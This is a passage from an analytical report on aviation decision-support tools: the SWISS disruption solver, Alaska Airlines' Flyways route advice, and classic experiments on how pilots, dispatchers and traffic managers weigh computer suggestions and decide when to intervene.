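To see what could close the gap, let the true cost of a plan be the model's estimate plus *e*, the costs that the estimate misses. The true saving from the solver's plan is then

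200,000 + *e*(controller's plan) − *e*(solver's plan).

The controller's plan was actually cheaper only if the model left out at least USD 200,000 more in costs from the solver's plan than from the controller's. For example, the solver's plan may have used up a spare aircraft that the airline needed that evening. The model probably does favor the solver's plan somewhat, because a controller may choose a plan partly for reasons the model leaves out, while a solver that compares a great many plans tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates. Still, USD 200,000 is a lot for the model to leave out after a fault on a single aircraft.

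The model included the cost of hotels, rebooking and cancelled flights. It also assumed that every passenger would claim full compensation, which certainly made some costs look higher. If USD 150,000 of the gap was compensation and only half of the passengers claimed it, the real gap would be USD 125,000. Davies et al. call their cost tool well calibrated but publish no comparison between its estimates and the final bills. Such a comparison would take time because European rules give passengers several years to claim.

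The controller may also have lacked information that the solver had. According to Davies et al., the new system showed SWISS controllers the full operating cost of a flight for the first time. If the controller didn't have those figures, part of the USD 200,000 reflects the value of seeing them. The airline could have gained that part from a better display, without a solver.

Finally, this is a single case, which the system's developers chose to report. They call it an anecdote and don't say which plan SWISS followed. The case makes it plausible that the solver can find much cheaper repairs than an experienced person, but it can't show how often this happens.

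The solver more clearly changed when SWISS rebooks passengers. The airline used to wait until they reached the hub, where they had many onward flights to choose from. It now rebooks them as soon as a disruption to their journey becomes apparent, and can often send them through a different hub. This may save hotel and compensation costs, but Davies et al. consider it too early to estimate how much. The passenger solver has operated only since February 2025, so the 222,714 changes all predate it.

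### What Flyways proposes

At Alaska Airlines, the tool advises dispatchers on the routes of individual flights but does not repair the schedule. The airline tried Flyways AI, from Air Space Intelligence, in 2020 and adopted it in 2021. Dispatchers usually chose from a menu of ready-made routes, according to Kahn (2021) in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*. They might use one route from Seattle to Boston in a westerly wind and another in a southerly wind. Working out a custom route could take a person 30 to 40 minutes, according to Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*. Kwon reports that dispatchers typically had about 20 flights each, so they rarely had time for this.

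Flyways predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft, and alerts the dispatcher if it finds a better route than the one they are planning. For example, a slight change of path might bring a more favorable wind and save seven minutes. The software also covers all of Alaska's flights together. Before Alaska used it, two dispatchers sitting across from each other could unknowingly plan for two flights to reach Boston at the same moment, and air traffic control might then make them circle.

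The dispatcher decides whether to use the route and submits the flight plan to the FAA through the airline's older planning software. Because the dispatcher shares legal responsibility for the flight, refusing a route that seems unsafe is part of the job. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, told Kwon that Flyways needs no additional FAA oversight because people remain in control. This argument depends on how well dispatchers check the routes, and it would be weaker if they accepted every proposal.

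### What 32 percent measures

The six-month trial began in May 2020, according to Time. Flyways found a possible improvement on 64 percent of mainline flights, which are those that Alaska flies itself and not through regional partners. Dispatchers "evaluated and accepted" 32 percent of its recommendations, in the words of the companies' press release, which appears in World Airline News' *Alaska Airlines and Airspace Intelligence announce first of its kind partnership* (2021). If Flyways made about one proposal for each of these flights, the share of all mainline flights that used a proposed route was

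0.64 × 0.32 ≈ 0.20, or about one in five.

Unlike the SWISS figure, this one is an acceptance rate, the share of all proposals that dispatchers accepted. The other 68 percent may include proposals that dispatchers never examined as well as ones they refused, because a dispatcher responsible for 20 flights could simply ignore an alert.

Alaska also reported that Flyways saved 480,000 gallons of fuel in the trial and an average of 5.3 minutes per flight. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 13 gallons a minute, so 480,000 gallons is about 37,000 minutes of flying, or 7,000 flights at 5.3 minutes each. That is fewer than 40 flights a day, so the average almost certainly covers only flights that used a proposed route. If one in five mainline flights did, the average saving across all of them was closer to one minute.

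### Why dispatchers refuse

Pasha Saleh, the Alaska manager who introduced Flyways, gave Kahn two reasons why dispatchers may decline a route it proposes. The route may lead straight toward a storm because the software predicts that the storm will have cleared by the time the aircraft arrives, and a dispatcher who doubts the forecast may prefer to go around. Dispatchers also know that the FAA prefers certain routes and may reject an alternative even if it is more efficient.

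Refusing the storm route can be right even if the forecast is usually correct. Suppose the route saves 5 minutes if the storm clears but costs 30 if it does not, because the aircraft must then make a long detour. If *q* is the probability that the storm is still there, the average saving is

5(1 − *q*) − 30*q* = 5 − 35*q* minutes.

This is positive only if *q* is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. If the software correctly predicts that storms will clear 80 percent of the time, following it loses two minutes on average. If it is right 95 percent of the time, following it saves more than three minutes. A dispatcher therefore needs to know how often such forecasts fail. Buckendorf told Kahn that Flyways can readily explain why it recommends a route, but a record of past errors would be more useful here.

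An airline could address the second reason by recording which routes the FAA has approved or rejected. The tool could then avoid proposing routes that the FAA would probably reject, or at least warn the dispatcher. Some uncertainty would remain, because what the FAA accepts also depends on that day's traffic and weather.

It is not clear how common either reason is. Saleh described them from a manager's position, and neither company has published a count. In Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways*, dispatcher Brad Ward praises the new tools' speed and precision but does not explain any refusals. The data should exist, however, because the software prompts dispatchers for an explanation whenever they reject a plan, according to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*.

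The developers use the answers to improve Flyways, but they leave some of the data out because, Kwon explains, the software would otherwise imitate the dispatchers. Such imitation could also make the acceptance rate misleading. Suppose Flyways makes 64 proposals and dispatchers accept 20, or 31 percent. The developers then train it to withhold 24 that dispatchers always refuse. Dispatchers now accept 20 out of 40, so the rate rises to 50 percent even though the routes are no better. If dispatchers were refusing some of the 24 only out of habit, the airline also loses the chance to change their minds.

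### Whether acceptance rose

Alaska expected dispatchers to accept more proposals as they got used to the software. The reports from 2021 differ on whether they did. According to Popular Science, the rate remained at about 30 percent once Flyways was in routine use. But Saleh told Travel Weekly that dispatchers took the advice about half the time. He may have been giving a rough figure, or counting differently.

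When Alaska Airlines renewed its contract in 2024, it reported that Flyways had found possible improvements on 55 percent of flights and had saved over 1.2 million gallons of fuel the year before. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts the saving at roughly a million gallons a year. For comparison, Alaska burned about 750 million gallons a year before the pandemic.

The trial saved 480,000 gallons of fuel in six months, a rate of 960,000 a year, even though the pandemic had sharply reduced flying. An Alaska vice president told Kahn that savings would grow as flights returned and more dispatchers used the tool. Savings have hardly grown, so there is no sign here of a large rise in acceptance. But the time saved per flight also fell, according to Kwon, from 5.3 minutes in the trial to 2.7 in the first nine months of 2022, so dispatchers could have accepted more proposals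 that each saved less.

Several things could explain the smaller savings. Dispatchers may have learned from Flyways and started planning better routes themselves, which would leave less for it to improve. The skies also became busier. Saleh told Skift (2021) that Alaska was getting "an outsized benefit" because no other airline had the software. Delta and United now use the company's products, and the FAA has hired it to help organize traffic nationwide. But Buckendorf expected more users to improve the routes for everyone, because the software would have more data to learn from. The published savings are too coarse to show which effect is stronger.

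Bret Peyton, who manages Alaska's control center, told Rose that dispatchers were skeptical at first but came round relatively quickly once they saw results. Their acceptance rate could still have stayed the same throughout, because a dispatcher can value a tool for the one route in three that is good and keep rejecting the other two.

### The same rate with good or bad judgment

The published figures for the two airlines overlap only in the share of flights that the tools affected.

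| | SWISS, 2022–2025 | Alaska Airlines, 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Operations controller | Dispatcher |
| What the tool proposes | A plan with many changes | A route for one flight |
| Share of proposals accepted | Not published | 32% |
| Share of all changes that came from the tool | 26% | Not published |
| Share of flights affected | 24.7% | About 20%, by calculation |

Even this comparison is loose, because an affected flight at SWISS might have a different aircraft, while one at Alaska took a different path. Still, it suggests that both tools influenced a substantial minority of flights and that people at both airlines made most decisions without them.

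Even a complete set of acceptance rates would not show whether people chose well. Suppose Flyways makes 100 proposals, where each good one saves 5 minutes and each bad one loses 10. One dispatcher accepts 32 proposals, all of them good. Another accepts 32 at random, and a third accepts everything. The table gives the average total minutes each dispatcher would save with a mediocre tool and with a better one.

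| Dispatcher's choice | 60 of 100 proposals are good | 90 of 100 proposals are good |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 32, all good | 160 | 160 |
| Accepts 32 at random | −32 | 112 |
| Accepts all 100 | −100 | 350 |

With the mediocre tool, the selective dispatcher adds a lot of value, and accepting every suggestion is worse than switching the tool off. With the better tool, the same dispatcher misses more than half of the possible savings. An acceptance rate of 32 percent is consistent with both situations, and also with a dispatcher who chooses at random.

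To find out which of these describes Alaska's dispatchers, someone would have to estimate what would have happened on the routes they refused. Flight records cover only the routes aircraft flew, so the estimate would have to come from a model of the weather and traffic. If Flyways supplied that model, the comparison would have the same weakness as the one at SWISS, because it would use the tool's own predictions to judge whether dispatchers were right to doubt them.

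## Experiments with pilots and dispatchers: what a computer's suggestion does to judgment

In an experiment, researchers can set a problem for which they already know that the computer's suggestion is poor, whereas flight records can't show whether dispatchers were right to refuse a route. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) did this with 30 airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. When the computer showed its route without being asked, four out of ten pilots chose to fly between two severe thunderstorms, compared with one of the ten who had to find a route themselves.

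These experiments provide more direct evidence than the airlines' collapses that a computer's suggestion can lead someone away from a better judgment. However, the groups were small and the software dates from the early 1990s.

### Three versions of one planning tool

The researchers built a program for changing the route of an aircraft that is already in the air. One screen showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the fuel, flying time and expected turbulence for each route. There were three versions:

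- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program calculated the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a recommended route as soon as the problem appeared. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The instructions told pilots that they could accept it, keep the original plan or develop their own.

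Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. After about an hour and a half of training, they solved the same four problems in the same order while thinking aloud. Every version gave access to the same weather data.

All three versions of the program treated the forecast as certain when searching for a route. This made them brittle, meaning they could fail in situations their designers had not foreseen or allowed for. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton list several sources of brittleness. Designers may not think of a situation, misjudge how the program will behave in it, or make a mistake in building what they intended. They may also simplify the problem on purpose, as the designers of the KLM optimizer did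 when they left out deadheading.

The usual protection is to let a person make the final decision. Smith and McCoy (1991) argue in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project, that the advice to keep a person "in the loop" is too vague to be of much use, because people make mistakes too. They say what matters is how a particular person and a particular program will perform together in each kind of situation.

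### Where the suggestions helped

In one problem, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago. The southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour attractive. But the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds, so going south took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south, compared with one with the request version and none with the automatic version.

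Three of the pilots who were sketching had never opened the wind display, so they didn't know about the headwinds. Only three of the ten pilots with the request version opened it, but nine of the ten went north, presumably because the program proposed it, and so avoided the consequences of an incomplete check.

In another problem, the flight had just taken off from Portland for the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their routes chose that one, and six stayed farther north.

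The pilots' remarks explain this difference. Pilots sketching a route had to pick each next navigation point, and at one place the shorter leg ran close to the storm. To choose, they zoomed in on the map and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved farther north than forecast. Most pilots who were given a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather, and never examined that choice closely.

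All of these routes were reasonable, so the problem shows a change in thinking but not an error. Layton and colleagues admit that they had not predicted this change. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but, like the pilots who checked the finished route, they had not noticed that the forecast mattered in this problem.

A flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans had no clearly correct route. An isolated storm near Dallas was drifting northeast. Passing north of it saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, while passing south kept the aircraft out of the storm's path. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the northern route it suggested, compared with five with each of the other versions, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. Smith and McCoy quote one who accepted the three extra minutes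 because "that stuff's moving to the north". If suggestions do push pilots one way in such cases, the airline's decisions become more uniform but not necessarily better.

### A route between two thunderstorms

The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms covered a large area. One on the planned route reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. The automatic version suggested an eastern detour that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation, but it passed between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas can change quickly, and these two might grow together while the aircraft was between them.

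A pilot who allowed light turbulence and light precipitation could get the program to suggest a western route that Layton and colleagues consider much better. They chose this weather from real data because it would make the automatic version suggest a poor route.

| Number of pilots, out of ten, who | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's route near the Portland storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
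| Took the efficient northern route from Oakland | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Took the poor eastern route from Cheyenne | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Went north of the storm near Dallas | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The request version could also produce the eastern route if the pilot asked for no turbulence and no precipitation. That may be why three pilots using that version chose the route, although nothing appeared on their screens unless they asked for it.

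Whether automatic suggestions are worth having depends on how often they are poor and how much harm a poor one does. The Oakland problem suggests a gain of 3.2 minutes per flight over sketching, since four pilots in ten avoided a loss of eight minutes. The Cheyenne problem suggests that a poor suggestion leads an extra three pilots in ten to accept it. Let *f* be the share of flights with a poor suggestion, and *K* the average loss in minutes when a pilot accepts one. Then suggestions help overall if

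3.2(1 − *f*) > 0.3*Kf*.

If accepting a poor route wastes an hour, suggestions are worthwhile as long as fewer than about 15 percent of them are poor. If it does harm equivalent to losing ten hours, because it occasionally damages an aircraft or injures someone, the limit is below 2 percent. Groups of ten are far too small to make these figures reliable, but the calculation shows how a tool can improve most decisions and still do more harm than good.

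### Why pilots accepted the poor route

All 30 pilots looked at the radar display, so those who accepted the eastern route had not simply ignored the weather. With the automatic version, nine out of ten pilots worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five who were sketching and three who had the request version. This comparison may make the automatic version look better than it was, because its users started with one route on the screen and had to produce only one more. Still, the pilots who received the suggestion did not examine noticeably less information than the others, so missing data explains little of their choice.

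Several pilots with the automatic version produced a western route but rejected it because the forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They found no other alternative, so they went back to the eastern route by default. They didn't weigh the turbulence in the west against the danger that the storms in the east would grow, and their remarks showed no sign that they had considered how uncertain the eastern forecast was.

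Psychologists call this way of choosing elimination by aspects. People drop an option because it fails on one point, without comparing the options as a whole. The suggestion may also have influenced which point the pilots picked. According to the instructions, the computer had looked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, a standard that the eastern route meets and the western one does not. Layton and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what the pilots said.

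The pilots seem to have had the informal knowledge of storms they needed, but it did not affect their decisions. One pilot who accepted the suggestion told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route. Smith and McCoy report that all four pilots who chose the eastern route with the automatic version concluded in the debriefing that the route was very poor.

Pilots could make the same error without a suggestion. One pilot with the sketching version built the eastern route himself, leg by leg, choosing each point to stay away from the nearest storm. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole, and he too preferred the western route afterwards. Others had trouble finding any good route. Two made six attempts each before settling on one, and another chose a detour that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

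Layton and colleagues dislike the label "overreliance" because a designer can't learn from it which part of the pilots' reasoning went wrong. But trust may well have contributed. The program's suggestions for the first two problems were good, so pilots with the automatic version had some reason to expect another good one on the third. Because everyone met the problems in the same order, the experiment can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of seeing a route early.

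### How much the small groups can prove

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in a NASA report on the same pilots, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design made "four times as many" pilots accept a poor plan, which means four pilots against one. If the automatic and sketching versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 30 percent of the time. With four acceptances out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The researchers would have needed about 32 pilots for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10 and 40 percent.

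The evidence for differences on the other flights is stronger. Chance alone would produce the Portland result less than 0.5 percent of the time and the Oakland result about 4 percent of the time. The pilot data are therefore much better evidence that suggestions change people's choices than that they make those choices worse.

An interim count adds some support. In 1991, with a few pilots still to be tested, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots had chosen the poor route with the automatic version, one of seven with the sketching version and none of nine with the request version. The request version's figure doesn't fit its final count of three in ten, most likely because the interim report counted only pilots who later called their own choice poor.

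Dispatchers are in one respect a better test than pilots, because they plan routes every day. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. In the 1997 paper, Smith, McCoy and Layton draw on both groups, 57 people in all. They conclude that an early suggestion can change how people assess the situation and compare alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

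The experiment used real weather and a simulated aircraft that burned fuel like a Boeing 757. But each pilot decided alone, whereas on a US flight the captain and dispatcher can question each other's plan. There were no passengers on board, and the simulated flights ended before anyone could see whether the gap between the storms closed. A real crew might have seen the storms growing and turned away in time. On the other hand, the participants had only one flight to think about, and a dispatcher with 20 might check a suggestion less carefully.

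### Does planning first protect people?

An obvious remedy is to have people make their own plan before they see the computer's. The pilot experiment did not test this, although later researchers have cited it in support. No pilot had to settle on a route first and then compare it with the computer's. Pilots with the sketching version never saw a suggestion, and those with the request version could ask for one whenever they liked. Some asked after only a brief look at the weather.

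In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether it matters if people see a computer's suggestions before or after making their own. The participants were 18 members of the US armed forces. The program, Weasel, lists the ways an enemy might arrange its units, given assumptions about its position and habits. Each participant solved three problems. On one, they made their own list and then chose between it and Weasel's. On another, they made their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. On the third, they saw Weasel's list before starting their own. The researchers varied which method each participant used for which problem.

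For one problem, Weasel's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. Five participants made the same omission after seeing the list, although the paper elsewhere gives the number as three. Four of the five had made their own list first. Only one participant made the omission when working unaided.

This result is very weak evidence against planning first, because two of the three methods had participants make their own plan before seeing Weasel's list. If the researchers balanced the methods evenly, 12 people planned first on this problem and 6 saw the list first. In that case, 4 of the 12 copied the error, compared with 1 of the 6, and that difference means very little with so few people. The result does show that people who plan first can still copy an error. In one of the methods, participants also had to accept or reject Weasel's list as a whole, so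 anyone who preferred it for other reasons also accepted the omission.

Experience did not protect people either. Three of the five were experts, although there were only five experts among the 18 participants. The tool still helped overall. Two independent evaluators gave higher scores to the lists that participants made with Weasel, and the less experienced participants improved so much that they were no longer clearly behind the experts. Even on the problem with the faulty list, the average score did not fall. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. A person can add to the list, whereas the pilots had to notice that the only route offered was bad.

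According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), student volunteers doing cockpit tasks made the wrong move about 65 percent of the time when the computer gave them a deliberately false prompt, even though the flight instruments contradicted it. This is higher than the pilots' 40 percent, but the tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that professionals are more resistant to bad suggestions. The students could have detected the error by reading an instrument, while the pilots had no display showing that the eastern route was poor and had to judge for themselves how far to trust a forecast.

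All of these tools are old, and newer ones may not share their faults. A modern planner can work with a range of possible storm movements instead of one forecast, so it should suggest a route like the eastern one less often. Dispatchers may also resist bad suggestions better than the experiments imply once they know a tool well. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines may decline a route for much the same reason, when they doubt that a storm will clear. But people who use a tool that is rarely wrong get little practice in noticing its errors. The early experiments are therefore still a reason to test how people respond to a new tool's bad suggestions, but their percentages do not apply to it.

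### When to step in

In the flight-planning experiments, no route took effect until the pilot chose it. Under management by exception, which the FAA has also used in planning airline routes, a plan takes effect unless someone intervenes, so the supervisor has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), studied this decision with air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft apart and have a different job from an airline's operations controllers.

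At the time, aviation planners were proposing to let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would take over only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods gathered four controllers, who averaged almost 14 years' experience, in front of a mock radar display. A dispatcher and a pilot joined them to represent the users of the airspace. All six had studied invented rulebooks for the future system.

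In the incident the paper describes, an aircraft lost its radio just after its crew reported starting to climb. Its altitude reports stopped too. It was about to cross a stream of rush-hour traffic, and nobody could agree whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport, continue to its home base, or circle near its destination until its scheduled arrival time.

One air traffic controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would overload the controllers and waste airspace. Letting pilots keep control but announce each maneuver in advance was also proposed, but it would have flooded the radio with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft would have left guided and unguided aircraft mixed together. A general warning was not much use because nobody could tell the other pilots what the silent aircraft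 would do. In the end, one participant asked whether they had to do anything at all.

Dekker and Woods attribute this paralysis to the way timing limits how air traffic controllers can intervene. Early on, controllers don't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them. That is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong, and it reduces capacity and takes effort. If controllers wait, they learn which aircraft are in danger, but by then they have time to instruct only a few and must take close control of each. The situation may also have become too difficult to take over safely.

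An invented example makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a problem will get out of hand, causing a loss of *L* unless the supervisor prevents it. Stepping in costs *c*. It always works if done early, but after waiting to see whether it is needed, it works only with probability *s*. The average costs are:

- *c* for stepping in now
- *p*[*c* + (1 − *s*)*L*] for waiting and then stepping in if necessary
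- *pL* for leaving the problem alone

With *p* = 0.2, *L* = 60 and *c* = 10, the results depend heavily on the chance that a late intervention works.

| Chance that stepping in late works | Step in now | Wait, then step in if necessary | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 11.6 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.8 | 12 |

If a late intervention usually works, waiting is clearly best. If it works only one time in five, the supervisor should step in immediately, even though four out of five of these early interventions will prove unnecessary. In the last row, a supervisor who has already waited should do nothing, because stepping in causes a loss of 10 and prevents an average loss of only 6. So it was not absurd to ask whether they had to do anything.

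An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone has to set its threshold. If the threshold is too low, the alarm interrupts the supervisor before there is good reason to act, and if it is too high, the supervisor has to take over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, such as an aircraft with a failed radio, from an exception, which is a sign that the people or machines dealing with the anomaly are not handling it well. A computer can detect many anomalies by comparing numbers with a limit, but judging whether others already have the problem under control is much harder.

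This was a small, exploratory study. The radar pictures did not move and there was no time limit, so participants foresaw that intervening late would be difficult but did not experience it. Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs in their other invented incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults get worse because they didn't know how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections.

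Training may make supervisors faster, but Dekker and Woods doubt that experience will teach them the right moment to step in. After a narrow escape, supervisors will probably intervene sooner. Each early intervention prevents the event that would have shown whether it was needed. As the interventions come to seem excessive, supervisors may gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next narrow escape.

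## The FAA and the airlines: when the planner lacks the airlines' knowledge

The FAA's traffic managers regulate how many aircraft enter each busy airport and area of the sky. They can see congestion building across the country, but not which flights matter most to each airline. An airline dispatcher may know that one flight carries 60 connecting passengers and that another has a crew about to reach its legal limit on working hours. But the dispatcher can't see how many other airlines have picked the same route.

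During the 1990s the FAA twice changed who chose flight routes. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) examined the results, looking at whether the people who controlled a plan had the knowledge they needed to make it. Two of the four researchers, Smith and McCoy, had also worked on the flight-planning experiments with pilots.

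### From direction to permission to exception

Before 1992, traffic managers mostly told airlines which route a flight could use, an approach Smith and colleagues call management by directive. The managers didn't know what a longer route would cost the airline and had no routine reason to ask.

In 1992 the FAA introduced management by permission, under which a plan needs approval before it takes effect. The FAA had a preferred route for each flight. An airline that wanted a different one sent a request to the FAA's national command center, where a specialist consulted the traffic managers in the affected regions and then approved or refused it. One airline sent 15,279 requests in a year, and the FAA approved 75 percent of them. The approved requests saved an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or about 1,170 pounds each.

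Airline staff also learned from the requests which routes the FAA would accept at which times of day, and traffic managers learned what the airlines wanted. The FAA eventually marked some frequently approved routes for automatic approval. But handling the requests took extra staff, and the airlines thought the FAA was sometimes too cautious.

So in 1995 the FAA moved to management by exception. Airlines could file the routes they preferred, within certain limits. Traffic managers watched for trouble and could suspend the program in part of the country, for example during severe weather. Air traffic controllers could still reroute a flight once it was in the air.

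Dispatchers now had control, but to use it well they had to predict congestion, which had been the traffic managers' job. They didn't have the traffic managers' information, and because they no longer had to ask for approval, they had fewer chances to learn it. One dispatcher said that planning under the new program was "like shooting ducks in the dark". Another regularly filed flights from Washington to Cincinnati at 35,000 or 39,000 feet, without being warned that controllers would hold them at 23,000 to 27,000 feet to keep them clear of crossing traffic.

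### How much fuel the new routes saved

To find out whether such complaints reflected a wider problem, Smith and colleagues collected five months of data from a major airline. The airline had used the new program 21,334 times and expected to save 17.7 million pounds of fuel compared with the FAA's preferred routes. The airline's computer did not allow for the chance that air traffic control would change the route after takeoff.

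The researchers grouped the flights by origin, destination, scheduled departure time and aircraft type, and kept the 267 groups with at least 20 flights. In 94 of them, or 35 percent, the aircraft routinely burned more fuel than predicted. At the 5 percent significance level the researchers used, chance would produce about 13 such groups. In about a fifth of the 94, the extra fuel exceeded the expected saving. One morning flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, should have saved 759 pounds, but on average it burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted, so it used 254 pounds more than the computer predicted for the FAA's route.

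This doesn't prove the FAA's route would have been better, because it compares actual fuel use on one route with predicted fuel use on the other. The prediction for the FAA's route may also have been too low. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the airline's model could be inaccurate. They still think the program saved a lot of fuel overall, though less than it could have.

### Los Angeles to Dallas

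Flights from Los Angeles to Dallas had the most regular problems, so four aviation students followed them on a traffic display in the summer of 1996. The airline often filed a route north of White Sands, a block of restricted airspace in New Mexico, while the FAA's preferred route ran south of it. Around noon, too many aircraft approached Dallas from the northwest, so traffic managers rerouted some of them in flight to the southern route.

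The table converts the published percentages into numbers of flights. The fuel columns cover only the flights that traffic managers sent south, and compare their fuel use with the predicted fuel use on the FAA's route.

| Departure from Los Angeles | Flights observed | Filed the northern route | Sent back south | Expected change in fuel | Actual change in fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 a.m. | 41 | 23 | 16 | −3.5% | +0.4% |
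| 7:15 a.m. | 42 | 22 | 14 | −4.5% | +0.3% |
| 7:45 a.m. | 36 | 18 | 2 | −3.4% | +1.9% |
| 8:15 a.m. | 41 | 20 | 4 | −2.3% | +0.1% |
| 11:10 a.m. | 29 | 18 | 3 | −3.0% | +2.7% |

Two-thirds of the flights that left at 7:00 or 7:15 and tried the northern route had to turn south, compared with about one in six of the later departures. Each fuel figure for the later departures comes from only two to four flights, so these figures are much less reliable than the counts.

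A dispatcher with this table could plan better. The 7:00 flight needs enough fuel for the southern route, while the 7:45 flight will probably get through. The traffic managers in Texas already knew about the noon rush, and one of them described it to the researchers in detail.

### Matching control with knowledge

Smith and colleagues conclude from such cases that whoever controls a decision needs access to the relevant knowledge and data, either directly or by talking to the people who have them. Otherwise the decision may be wasteful or even dangerous.

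The danger is clearest in their account of a flight from Dallas to Miami. The dispatcher saw thunderstorms moving across southern Florida and recommended a route down the east coast, ahead of the weather. The captain agreed, and air traffic control approved the change. But the next controller had too much traffic on that coast and sent the aircraft back to the west. The captain accepted this without telling the dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other flights and thought the problem was solved.

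By the time the aircraft neared Miami, the storm had closed the airport. The suitable alternative airports were either closed by thunderstorms or on the far side of them. The crew ran low on fuel and had to fly through the line of storms in very heavy turbulence, though nobody was seriously hurt. The captain and the air traffic controller had control of the route, but the dispatcher had the weather information that should have ruled it out.

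One remedy is to give the captain the dispatcher's weather map. It would probably have helped here, but nobody can absorb every kind of information that might matter. A captain with a good map may also call the dispatcher less often, which would weaken the check that their joint responsibility provides. Another remedy is software that alerts the dispatcher when a flight changes course, but the dispatcher may come to depend on the alerts and miss a problem the designers didn't foresee. Smith and colleagues suggest that several partial remedies together may be safer than any one of them.

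Some knowledge is useful even when it is learned after the event. In April 1998 an airline filed the same route from Chicago to Atlanta for the same morning flight 21 times. On average the flight burned 20 percent more fuel than the basic estimate, and 43 percent of the time it had to circle before landing. Software that compares filed routes with flown ones can reveal such a pattern, and when both have time, dispatchers can ask traffic managers what causes it. This works for recurring problems, such as a daily noon rush, but not for predicting a storm on the day.

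The FAA can also give control to the person who has the knowledge. On busy evenings, one area of high-altitude airspace north of New York filled up, and traffic managers often stopped all departures through it for about 45 minutes. Sending a few short flights out at 22,000 feet would have reduced the congestion, but the airlines couldn't tell in advance which flights needed to stay low. Under a new procedure, traffic managers warn the airlines at least two hours ahead. Each airline can exempt flights that can't use the lower altitude, and loads the others with enough fuel for either altitude. Shortly before takeoff, traffic managers decide which flights stay low and ask the crews to agree.

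This arrangement makes good use of what each side knows. The airline says in advance which options it can accept, and the traffic manager chooses among them using the latest traffic information. The drawback of an exemption is that the flight may have to wait on the ground instead.

### Why an airline might hide a cancellation

In the cases so far, people lacked knowledge because nobody had told them, but in a ground delay program an airline could have a good reason to withhold what it knew. The FAA has fewer arrival slots than flights in these programs, and until the late 1990s it ordered the queue by the most recent arrival time it had for each flight, so an airline that reported a problem could lose its place.

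Suppose a storm closes an airport until noon, and from then on the airport can take one arrival every 15 minutes. Airline A has flights A1 and A2, and airline B has flights B1 and B2. A1 was due at 11:45, B1 at 11:50, B2 at 11:55 and A2 at 12:00. If all four fly, they land in that order at 12:00, 12:15, 12:30 and 12:45.

Now A1 breaks down and airline A decides to cancel it. If the airline reports this at once, the other three flights move up and A2 lands at 12:30. If it waits until the FAA has assigned the slots, it keeps A1's slot at noon. Airlines could already make some exchanges among their own flights, so it can then cancel A1 and give the slot to A2, which lands on time. With prompt reporting, A2 would have landed half an hour later, and B1 and B2 would each have landed a quarter of an hour earlier.

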